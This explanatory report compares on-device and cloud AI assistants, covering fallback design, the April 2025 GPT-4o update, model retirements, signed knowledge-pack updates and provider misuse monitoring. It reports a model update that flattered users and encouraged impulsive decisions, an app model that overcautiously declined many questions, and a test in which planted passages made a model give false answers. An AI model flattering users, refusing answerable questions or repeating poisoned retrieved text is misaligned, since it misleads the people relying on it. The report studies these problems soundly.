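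The medical app also shows that too much caution can make answers less useful. The model avoided answering in about a third of cases under its original instructions, typically by telling the user to see a doctor. New instructions cut this to 3.2% and doubled the share of key facts in its answers, but potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%. Ren rejected another Google model of the same size that gave fuller answers, because 11 of its 312 answers were flagged as dangerous, compared with one for Gemma 4 E4B.

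AI models did this grading, and no nurse or midwife has yet used the app in a clinic. With the older instructions, which produced shorter answers, a typical answer took 43 seconds on the main processor of a high-end tablet. The app works only in English, although most of its intended users speak Swahili.

### Local first, cloud first, or wait

Someone with an unreliable connection can use both an on-device model and a cloud model. A *local-first* app tries the on-device model first and uses the cloud if that fails, while a *cloud-first* app does the reverse. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, offers both as settings, along with one that uses only the device and one that uses only the cloud.

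Whether a fallback runs depends on the type of failure. According to Firebase's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps*, the local-first setting switches to the cloud when the local model is missing or cannot handle that type of request. A wrong answer does not trigger the switch. The cloud-first setting uses the local model if the device is offline, but returns an error for every other failure. It would therefore help someone on a train in a tunnel, but not someone who is online during an outage at the provider. A developer who wants to cover both cases has to catch the error and call the local model separately.

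Developers can also write their own rules for choosing between the device and the cloud. Google's *Hybrid inference* suggests considering network delay, battery level and the difficulty of the question. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses custom rules to divide proofreading and rewriting between the phone and the cloud.

A fallback can be prewritten text rather than an AI model. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile word game that uses a small on-device model to write hints. If the model fails, the game shows a ready-made hint, so it remains playable even if the model never works. Ready-made hints are dull but predictable. This approach suits tasks with a limited range of acceptable answers, such as directing a customer to the right form.

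AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* warns that a bad fallback can take years to cause trouble, and its author said in a 2019 note on the article that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. A fallback that rarely runs can break without anyone noticing. In a cloud-first assistant, for example, the local model may be missing from the disk when the connection fails. A local-first app avoids this problem because people use the local model every day, but they get weaker answers even when a better model is available.

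#### Silent downgrade

A fallback can also replace a strong model with a weak one without telling the user. Someone who trusts the cloud model may then rely just as much on the local one. Firebase labels each response with where inference ran, but the app's developer decides whether to show that label. The same substitution can happen entirely in the cloud. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) said that smaller versions of the models would take over once a user reached a usage limit.

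*Enabling Next-Generation Cloud-Connected Bionic Limbs Through 5G Connectivity* (2025) proposes a local fallback for artificial limbs. A remote computer normally helps the wearer move individual fingers. If the connection drops, a simpler controller in the limb takes over and recognises only basic grips. The limb could then alert the wearer that it has lost some abilities. An assistant could similarly display a notice that it is offline and may be less accurate.

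#### Queued work and duplicated actions

Some tasks can wait until the connection returns. An assistant might save a note immediately and queue an email for later. Wong's *Can a Local AI Workflow Survive Temporary Internet Loss?*, a guide from the home-server company ZimaSpace, recommends keeping such tasks visible to the user as pending. The user can then cancel an email that is no longer needed.

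The difficult case is a connection that fails halfway through. Suppose an assistant sends an order to a shop and the link drops before the confirmation arrives. The assistant cannot tell whether the shop received the order. AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems* notes that it is "impossible always to know whether something failed". The customer may get two deliveries if the assistant tries again, or none if it doesn't.

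The usual solution is to give every task a permanent identifier. If the shop receives the same identifier twice, it returns the original confirmation instead of creating a second order. Engineers call such an operation idempotent because repeating it has no further effect. If the service does not support this, the assistant should check whether the first attempt worked before retrying. A system with a local fallback needs the same protection, because the local model might complete a task while an earlier copy is still queued for the cloud.

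### When a fallback is worth having

Suppose that a cloud model answers 90% of questions correctly and a local one 60%, and that the local setup works 99.9% of the time. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements. If the user can reach the cloud model for a share *p* of questions, the shares of correct answers are:

cloud only = 0.9 × p

local only = 0.999 × 0.6 ≈ 0.6

cloud first with a local fallback = 0.9 × p + (1 − p) × 0.999 × 0.6

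The first three rows of the table show results when the user can reach the cloud 60% of the time. The others show results for a local model with abstention checks, which are assumed to stop half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its correct ones.

| Design | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | 54% | 6% | 40% |
| Local only | 60% | 40% | Under 1% |
| Cloud first, local fallback | 78% | 22% | Under 1% |
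| Local only, with checks | 54% | 20% | 26% |
| Cloud first, local fallback with checks | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| Local first with checks, cloud for declined questions | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Combining the cloud with a local fallback gives by far the most correct answers, but also more than three times as many wrong ones as the cloud alone. Most questions that would have gone unanswered get a correct answer, but many others get a wrong one.

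The local model alone gives more correct answers than the cloud alone when the connection works less than about 67% of the time (0.6 ÷ 0.9). Few people have a connection that bad over a whole year. Even in Iran, a typical user could have reached a foreign cloud assistant for at most about 76% of 2026, so the cloud alone would have answered up to 68% of questions correctly over the year. But during the 87-day shutdown, it would have answered almost none. For the user in the earlier example, who could reach ChatGPT 99.14% of the time, adding the local fallback would raise the share of correct answers only from 89.2% to 89.7%.

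Wrong answers can do harm, however, and whether a fallback helps depends on how much. Let *c* be the number of correct answers it takes to make up for one wrong answer, and count no answer as zero. Using the local model then does more good than harm if:

0.6 − 0.4 × c > 0, which means c < 1.5

Connection quality is not part of this condition because it affects how often the fallback runs, not whether its answers are worth having. For birthday party ideas, *c* may be close to zero, so almost any local model is better than nothing. For a drug dose, *c* could be 10 or more, and the assistant would do better to stay silent and let the nurse open the guideline.

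Abstention checks raise the limit on *c*. With them, the local model gives 54% correct and 20% wrong answers, so it is useful as long as *c* is below 2.7. If one wrong answer cancels out one correct answer, using only a local model without checks is better than using only the cloud when the link works less than about 25% of the time. Adding checks raises that threshold to about 42%.

The Raspberry Pi results show more realistically what checks can achieve. When the 7-billion-parameter model alone determined which questions to decline, it gave about 1.7 correct answers for every wrong one. The format check raised this ratio to 2.5, and the similarity threshold raised it to about 3.2. The support check left it at 3.2 while removing more correct answers, so it made the system worse. These ratios depend on the mix of questions, two-thirds of which the model should have declined, so a deployer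 would have to measure them on its own users' questions.

The order in which the models are tried also matters. In the example, the local-first design with checks uses the cloud for about 16% of questions, compared with 60% for cloud first. That saves money and keeps more data on the device, but 68% of the answers are correct instead of 76%, because the checks miss some of the local model's mistakes and those questions never go to the cloud model.

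In either design, unanswered questions can go into the queue. When the connection returns, the cloud model could answer many of them, though it would probably get fewer than 90% right, since the questions a local model declines are likely to be harder than average.

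## Who decides which version runs

The calculations above assume that each model's accuracy stays the same. That holds for a model on the user's own machine as long as nobody changes the files. A cloud assistant can change suddenly, because the provider chooses which model answers, what instructions it gets and when to retire an old version.

### How a provider changes a cloud model

The provider of a cloud assistant can change it while keeping the same name. It can install new weights, rewrite the model's instructions, send some questions to another model, or cut the time the model spends on each answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include examples of all of these.

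New weights usually arrive in stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Staff run a candidate model on sets of test questions, check its safety, and chat with it to catch oddities that automatic tests miss. If it looks promising, they give it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compare their ratings and habits with those of people on the current version. A wider release follows, sometimes to certain customers first. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol went only to paid plans. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it was off for enterprise customers unless their administrators enabled it, according to 9to5Mac.

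Instructions are quicker to change because changing them requires no training. A system prompt is text that the provider places before each conversation to set the model's tone and rules, and users normally do not see it. In January 2026, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational.

Routing software can also pick a different model for each message. In 2025, ChatGPT's router sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to slower models that reason before answering. That October, OpenAI retrained its faster model, GPT-5 Instant, to handle such conversations and began sending many of them to it instead. From March 2026, ChatGPT switched paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not choose from the menu.

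A change to a model's settings can be the hardest to notice. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on questions at its Standard and Light settings. It accidentally reduced the Extended setting too, which people choose for difficult questions, and did not restore it until February 4. For 25 days, people using Extended saw the same model name and setting but got less reasoning.

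If a new version has problems, the provider can return to the previous one, a step engineers call a *rollback*. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because the company's monitoring software was flagging more content.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to it under the same name in about a year. The company began releasing another on April 24, and it had reached everyone by the next day.

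The new version flattered people. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. AI researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

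OpenAI traced the fault to training, in which reward signals (scores for the model's answers) determine which kinds of answer become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own.

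The staged release did not stop the update. The new version did well on the test questions, and people in the A/B test seemed to like it, perhaps because it flattered them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and put more weight on the favourable numbers. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle.

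The episode lasted about five days, a short time for a fault in software that hundreds of millions of people use, and users got the repair without installing anything. But the fault had reached them the same way, within two days, and they could not decline it. OpenAI has since promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release and to announce even subtle updates.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

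OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Enterprise and university customers kept the older models for 60 days, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*. Other users objected so strongly that OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

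On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company acknowledged that the loss would "feel frustrating for some users" but wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage is a weak measure of how many people wanted GPT-4o, because the model was no longer the default and OpenAI had brought it back only for subscribers, so most users could not have chosen it. If the figure refers to all ChatGPT users, and ChatGPT still had the roughly 700 million weekly users that TechRadar reported in August 2025, then 0.1% is about 700,000 people.

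Subscribers had told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and that they liked GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) called the model's style people-pleasing and noted that some users had become attached to it. So these users probably valued, in part, a milder form of the behaviour that OpenAI had treated as a fault in April 2025. In both cases, OpenAI decided which behaviour its users would get.

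A user's conversations and tools may keep working after a provider retires the model they ran on. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations moved to newer models. So did custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular task, although business and university customers could keep GPT-4o in theirs until April 3. After that date, a company that had tested a custom GPT on GPT-4o would be using a different model under the same name and instructions.

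### How long a customer can keep a version

Developers who use OpenAI's API have more control. They can ask for a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, so that a newer one does not silently replace it. This is called *version pinning*. They can also use a name such as chat-latest, which points to whichever model OpenAI currently uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI last pointed it to a new version on October 7, 2026.

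A pinned version lasts only until the provider shuts it down. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most API models and three for specialised ones, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. Preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI's actual notice periods have varied.

| Model and service | Announcement | Last day or shutdown date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
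| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5 in the API | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o in the API | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months |

OpenAI gave half as much notice for GPT-4o in the API as it promises in its general rule, and it doesn't explain why in its documentation. Even so, developers could use the model for 11 months after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated machines that keep a model running after its shutdown date.

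Customers who have fine-tuned an OpenAI model, or trained it further on their own examples, lose that version when OpenAI shuts down the underlying model. They would have to fine-tune a newer model, but OpenAI is closing its self-service tool for doing so. Organisations that use ChatGPT itself have less time. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, administrators can turn on older models only during a transition period.

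### A copy that stays the same

When users keep their own copy of a model, it has no shutdown date. They can run the same file for years, which helps if they need to repeat an earlier result. For example, a researcher can rerun an analysis, and a hospital can investigate a bad answer with the model that produced it.

Keeping the same weights does not quite guarantee the same answers, which also depend on the inference engine, the instructions and the settings. For their Raspberry Pi experiment, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recorded a digital fingerprint of every model file and the exact version of the engine. They also set the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. With all of this fixed, the same machine should normally give the same answer to the same question. A different processor may round slightly differently, which can change the choice between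 two almost equally likely tokens.

A downloaded model also keeps its faults until its user replaces it. If OpenAI had released the flattering April version of GPT-4o as a download, it could have published a better file the following week, but each user would have had to hear about it and install it. Many people would probably still be running the old one. Any fix to gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, would likewise have to be installed by each user.

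Holders can repair some faults themselves by rewriting the system prompt, replacing a wrong document or adding a check on the answers. OpenAI's first step in April 2025 was a new system prompt, which reduced much of the harm before the rollback. Faults in the weights are harder to remove, and most users lack the skill or equipment to retrain a model.

Even users who keep the same weights have reason to update the surrounding software, because an inference engine can have security flaws like any other program. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis cite earlier research on malicious model files, which can run harmful code when a program opens them. Formats that store only numbers avoid that particular danger.

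### When Apple or Google manages the local copy

A model on the user's device can still change without the user's involvement. Apple updates its on-device model with the operating system. Apple warns that its AI features may need extra storage around an update, while the device downloads new models and removes old ones. Someone who wants to keep the old model can decline the system update, but would miss its security fixes.

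Until September 2026, people could also delete the model. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's August guide, *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026), explains that one switch turned the features off and deleted the models. iOS 27 no longer has that switch, and security researcher Dormann (2026) found that upgrading turned the features back on for people who had disabled them. Users can still block some features through Screen Time, Apple's system of usage limits. In *How much storage does Apple Intelligence use on your iPhone?*, McClure (2026) describes disabling Apple Intelligence as more complicated than before but still worthwhile for the space it frees.

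Macs have changed in a similar way. macOS 27 downloads a model the next time the computer is online, and users cannot prevent this, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Taking up 30GB+ on Some Macs Running macOS 27* (2026). Turning off individual features doesn't delete the files, but AppleInsider's *How to remove Apple Intelligence models & reclaim storage in macOS 27* explains how to do so. MacRumors' *Mac Users Reclaim Storage With New Apple Intelligence Removal Tool* (2026) reports that a free program called RemoveMacAI deletes the models and blocks new downloads. These workarounds may stop working whenever Apple changes the system.

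Organisations can turn off individual features on the devices they manage. But during testing of the new systems, an Apple product manager confirmed in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, that organisations could not allow only the on-device features. Apple planned to add more controls.

A managed model can also depend on the provider's servers even when it runs on the device. heise online's *Apple fixes Apple Intelligence problem with iPhone 17* describes phones on which Apple Intelligence stopped working after a few days and had to be downloaded again. The download stalled, and owners had to wait for Apple to fix the problem on its servers.

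Google gives Chrome users a clearer way to refuse. They can disable on-device AI in the browser's settings (Android Authority, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*, 2026), and Google says the model will not then download again (PhoneArena, *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason*). Companies can disable it on their employees' computers through a policy, which also deletes the model. Without the model, Chrome loses the features that need it, such as some of its protection against scams.

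People who leave the feature on get whichever version Google supplies. Google says Chrome checks for a new version of Gemini Nano when the browser starts, downloads it in the background and switches to it without a pause. Users can look up the version on an internal Chrome page, but websites that use the model have no way to check it. A developer may therefore see an app's answers change without being able to record which version produced them. Google's guide describes no setting for keeping an older version, so users can either run the current one or turn the feature off.

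Microsoft has likewise used Windows Update to deliver Phi Silica, a small language model for some Windows laptops.

### How a disconnected machine checks an update

A machine that never goes online is safe from unwanted updates over the internet, but someone has to carry in any update it needs. The machine then needs a way to check that the update is genuine, undamaged and current.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis designed such a method for the document store that an offline assistant searches. They call each update a *knowledge pack*. It contains documents, an index for searching them and a manifest, which is a file that describes the contents. The publisher builds the pack on another computer because the work is slow on a small device. The Raspberry Pi took almost 29 minutes to convert 950 passages into the numbers used for searching, but only a few thousandths of a second to verify a finished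 pack. It makes these checks before using a new pack:

1. **Signature.** The publisher has a secret key, and the device has the matching public key. The publisher uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the manifest, and the device uses the public key to verify it. If anyone changes the manifest afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
2. **File hashes.** The manifest lists a hash for each file, a fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file does. The device recalculates the hashes and compares them. One signature on the manifest therefore protects all the files.
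3. **Sequence number.** Each new pack has a higher number than the last. The device rejects any pack whose number is not higher than that of the installed one. Otherwise someone could reinstall an old pack that still has a valid signature but contains, say, a drug dose that the publisher has since corrected.
4. **Expiry date.** The device rejects a pack that is past its date. This depends on the device's clock, which may be wrong on a machine that has been offline for a long time.
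5. **Revoked keys.** If someone steals the secret key, the publisher switches to a new one and tells devices to reject the old one. An air-gapped device learns of this only when somebody brings in the new list.
6. **Compatibility.** The index works only with the embedding model that produced it. With a different one, the device would compare unrelated numbers and find the wrong passages.

Sequence numbers also rule out the simplest way to undo a bad update, reinstalling the previous file. To return to an earlier set of documents, the publisher has to sign it again with a higher number. None of the checks can show that someone is withholding a newer pack.

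Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared a simple verifier, which checked only the signature and hashes, with one that made all six checks. They gave both verifiers nine invalid packs, one valid pack, and one pack with a correct signature but false contents.

| Pack | Signature and hashes only | All checks | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected | Signature |
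| One passage changed | Rejected | Rejected | File hash |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected | File hash |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected | Sequence number |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected | Sequence number |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected | Expiry date |
| Made for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected | Compatibility |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected | List of revoked keys |
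| Signed with a revoked key, but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected | Signature did not match the named key |
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted | Nothing |
| Correctly signed pack with false passages | Accepted | Accepted | Nothing |

The simple verifier accepted six of the nine invalid packs, and the full one rejected all nine. This was largely expected from the design, because the simple verifier never checked the properties that made those six packs invalid. The more informative result is that the extra checks added about 0.02 milliseconds to a verification that took about 4.5 milliseconds, so even a small device has little reason to skip them.

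The researchers' own mistake shows that these checks are easy to get wrong. Their first full verifier tested the signature against every key it knew, but checked only the key named in the manifest against the list of revoked keys. An attacker could therefore sign with a stolen, revoked key and name the current key in the manifest. The researchers found the flaw during review, corrected it and repeated the tests.

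The method still relies on three conditions that the paper did not test. An attacker must not be able to reset the stored sequence number, new lists of keys must be genuine, and a power cut during installation must not leave the device in an inconsistent state.

Similar checks could protect an update to the model's weights, but a person can't read changed weights the way they can read a changed document. Documents are also much smaller, which makes them easier to carry and check. However, they mainly supply facts, so a new knowledge pack would probably not stop a model from flattering users.

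### False content with a valid signature

For the last pack in the table, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose 30 questions that the 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. For each, they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave the same wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the result with the publisher's current key.

After the update, the model answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined 15 and gave a different answer to one. The false passages repeated the wording of the questions, so the search software ranked them highly. Each prompt had room for three passages, and false ones filled almost all of these places. For the same reason, the similarity threshold excluded none of them. The checks for whether a passage supported the answer removed only one of the 14 planted answers.

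This test favoured the attacker, because the researchers knew the questions in advance and wrote five false passages for each. An alert editor might notice such repetitive text. The researchers didn't test how few passages would be enough. Even without an attacker, a publisher can make an honest mistake.

A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's key approved exactly these files, but not that their contents are true or that the update is an improvement. The April version of GPT-4o came from OpenAI, so checking its origin would not have stopped it.

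Publishers therefore have to check the contents before signing, and a careful deployer can test a pack before using it. Staff could ask the old and new versions the same questions and look into every answer that changed. If an update spoiled 3% of the answers that matter to them, a random sample of 50 questions would include at least one spoiled answer about 78% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵⁰), and a sample of 100 about 95% of the time. An attacker who spoiled the answer to only one rarely asked question would probably escape notice.

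### A clinic and a home user

A clinic has good reason to keep a fixed version of an assistant. Its staff learn where the assistant tends to go wrong, and an unannounced change makes that experience less useful. Even new instructions can matter. In Ren's medical app, they made the answers more complete but also more often potentially harmful, which a clinic would want to know before the change reached patients.

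Keeping a version indefinitely would be dangerous too, because guidelines change and testers find new faults. The clinic can update documents more quickly than weights. If a guideline gives the wrong drug dose, staff should replace or remove the document the same day, even if that means an extra trip with a portable drive. New weights can alter any answer, so staff should try them on saved cases before the clinic starts using them. If testers discover a dangerous fault in the current weights, the clinic may have to stop using the assistant for the affected task until replacement weights pass testing.

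Some faults become obvious while a deployer waits to update. A clinic that delayed every update by a week would have avoided the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed within five days. But a week's delay would not have avoided the accidental cut in thinking time, which lasted 25 days. Waiting also works only because other people use the new version first, and it leaves any faults in the old version in place for another week.

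Most people at home won't keep test questions or read release notes, so automatic updates usually serve them better. The April fix reached people who had never heard of the problem, including those most at risk from an assistant that encouraged their worst impulses. With a local copy, they would have had to install the fix themselves.

Someone who has built a writing routine around one model's style could keep a local open-weight model for that work and use an updated cloud assistant for health or money questions. No provider could retire the local model on 15 days' notice, though it would not be GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered only as a cloud service.

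## What a provider can see, and what it cannot see on a local machine

OpenAI found GPT-4o's flattery problem within days because complaints and usage data from ChatGPT reached the company. Such data also helps a provider find criminals among its users, and it lets the provider's staff, and sometimes the police or a court, read what someone typed. Running a model on the user's own machine can keep such data from reaching the provider, but how completely depends on the software around the model and on who controls the machine.

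### From a conversation to a human reviewer

Encryption protects the text of a request on its way to a cloud assistant, but the provider's servers must decrypt it to answer. They usually also store it so that the user can return to the conversation later.

How long a provider keeps conversations depends on the account, the user's settings and the law. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumer conversations for five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. If a conversation was flagged as breaking its rules, Anthropic could keep it for up to two years. OpenAI normally erased deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. But in May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* ordered it to preserve them, with exceptions for some business customers, and that duty lasted until late September. Providers revise these periods,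 so anyone with confidential material should check the current terms for their type of account.

Software makes the first check for misuse. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company uses classifiers (models that sort text into categories, such as threats and harmless questions), reasoning models and blocklists. It also uses hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. Anthropic runs classifiers on both the user's request and Claude's answer. It also uses software that summarises large numbers of conversations to find patterns that no single message reveals.

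Trained staff at OpenAI then review what the software has flagged. They read the surrounding conversation and look at how the account has been used over time. They may dismiss the case, decide that the user has broken the rules, or pass it on for closer investigation.

This step matters because even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a serious plan to hurt someone, and the software catches 99% of these plans but also flags 0.1% of all other conversations. Out of 10 million conversations, it would flag 99 real plans and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so reviewers would read about 100 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. The numbers are invented, but any system that looks for rare events has this problem. A less sensitive system would expose fewer innocent people to review but miss more plans.

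If reviewers confirm a serious violation, OpenAI can ban the account and look for others belonging to the same person. Users can appeal.

### Referrals to the police

OpenAI notifies the police when its staff conclude that a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to other people. The user does not have to specify a target, method and time for the risk to qualify. When someone seems at risk of self-harm, ChatGPT suggests crisis services instead, and OpenAI may alert a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked.

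OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). If ChatGPT still had roughly 700 million weekly users, as in August 2025, that is about one referral for every 3.5 million users. OpenAI did not disclose how many referrals led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not said which figures it will include.

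According to APPSO (2026), a Chinese technology publication, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend and described where he would wait for her. Software flagged the conversations, OpenAI's reviewers read them, and the company alerted the FBI. The FBI passed the records to the local sheriff's office about six days before his arrest, and detectives compared them with text messages he had sent the woman. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

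The evidence in a Brazilian case is more disputed. Rijo describes a farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. The police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, and he spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI supplied only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators had to judge his intentions from his side of the conversation alone.

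Reviewers can also see a warning and decide not to report it. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person in Canada, and reviewers banned it without telling the police. Police allege that the same person killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge about eight months later (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that reviewers had found no credible and imminent plan, and that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would now refer the account to the police.

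The company also failed to link a second account to the attacker until the attacker's name became public, even though it had a system for catching banned users who return.

Anthropic reports some users too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counted two referrals within six weeks, one over an alleged threat to Anthropic's chief executive, and points out that Anthropic has published no threshold for either.

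### What the 2026 misuse reports contain

Routine enforcement involves far more people than these criminal cases. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That figure covers violations of any Anthropic policy, including the rules on which countries may use Claude, so most of the account holders may not have been trying to harm anyone. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026.

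Both companies also publish case studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In most of the cyberattacks, Claude carried out or coordinated part of the work instead of only answering questions. One Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, and its methods and choice of targets resembled those of state espionage. A French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles, though few real people seem to have responded to them.

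Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A separate Anthropic study gives a better idea of what ordinary attackers do. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. About two-thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware.

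OpenAI's 2026 reports deal mostly with scams and covert propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a fake dating agency that probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. OpenAI based this estimate largely on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and could not verify it. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed Israeli research institute. The October report covers Russian and Iranian propaganda (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI linked the largest group of accounts, more than 15,000, to a distillation campaign (The News International, *ChatGPT under attack?*, 2026).

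### How much misuse goes unseen

These reports cannot show how much misuse the companies missed. The number of accounts caught depends on two unknowns:

accounts caught = accounts misusing the service × share detected

The 832 attackers' accounts that Anthropic found could be 90% of a total of about 920, or 1% of a total of 83,200. If the number rises next year, attackers may have become more common or Anthropic may have become better at finding them.

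Some discoveries also depend on luck or outside help. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists such partners and public information among the company's usual sources of leads.

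Even when a provider has the full text, it may not know who wrote it. Some of the attackers in Anthropic's September report used API keys stolen from the company's customers. A key works like a password for software, so the attackers' requests appeared to come from those customers. One campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic also cannot see what happens to an influence operation after it goes live, so it has to rely on public information to find out whether anyone read the material.

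OpenAI's February report gives the clearest evidence of misuse beyond a provider's view. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then found matching posts on several websites, though hardly anyone had viewed them.

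The user's other reports described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that ran Chinese open-weight models on its own machines. OpenAI could match some of these claims to public posts but could not check many others. It learned about the local models only because someone used ChatGPT for the paperwork. OpenAI would have had no record of a group that used local models for everything, including its paperwork.

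### What reaches the provider in other arrangements

Setups other than the ordinary cloud assistant may send the provider much less of a conversation. The table separates conversation text from other data because a product can keep the text private and still report how people use the product.

| Arrangement | Text of the conversation | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud assistant | The provider receives all of it | Account details, time and network address |
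| Another company's app that calls a cloud model | Both companies receive it | The provider may not know who the end user is |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The servers process it, but by Apple's account its staff cannot read it | Approximate size, feature used and time taken |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | By Google's account, it stays on the computer | Update checks, and any usage or crash reports the browser sends |
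| Gemini on GDC connected | It can stay on the customer's premises | Probably some technical data, since Google manages the software |
| User-held model on a connected machine | It stays there unless a tool or cloud feature sends it out | Whatever the app and operating system report |
| User-held model offline, or GDC air-gapped | It stays on the machine or closed network | Nothing over a network |

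Usage statistics might record that someone opened a feature 12 times in a week, without any of the conversation's text. A crash report describes what a program was doing when it failed. It can include part of the computer's memory, which may contain fragments of a conversation. Users can often turn off such reports, but an app and the operating system may have separate settings.

Software between the user and a local model, such as Ollama with its cloud features, can also send the text elsewhere. A website that uses Gemini Nano supplies the prompt and receives the answer, so it could forward both to its own server even though Google receives neither.

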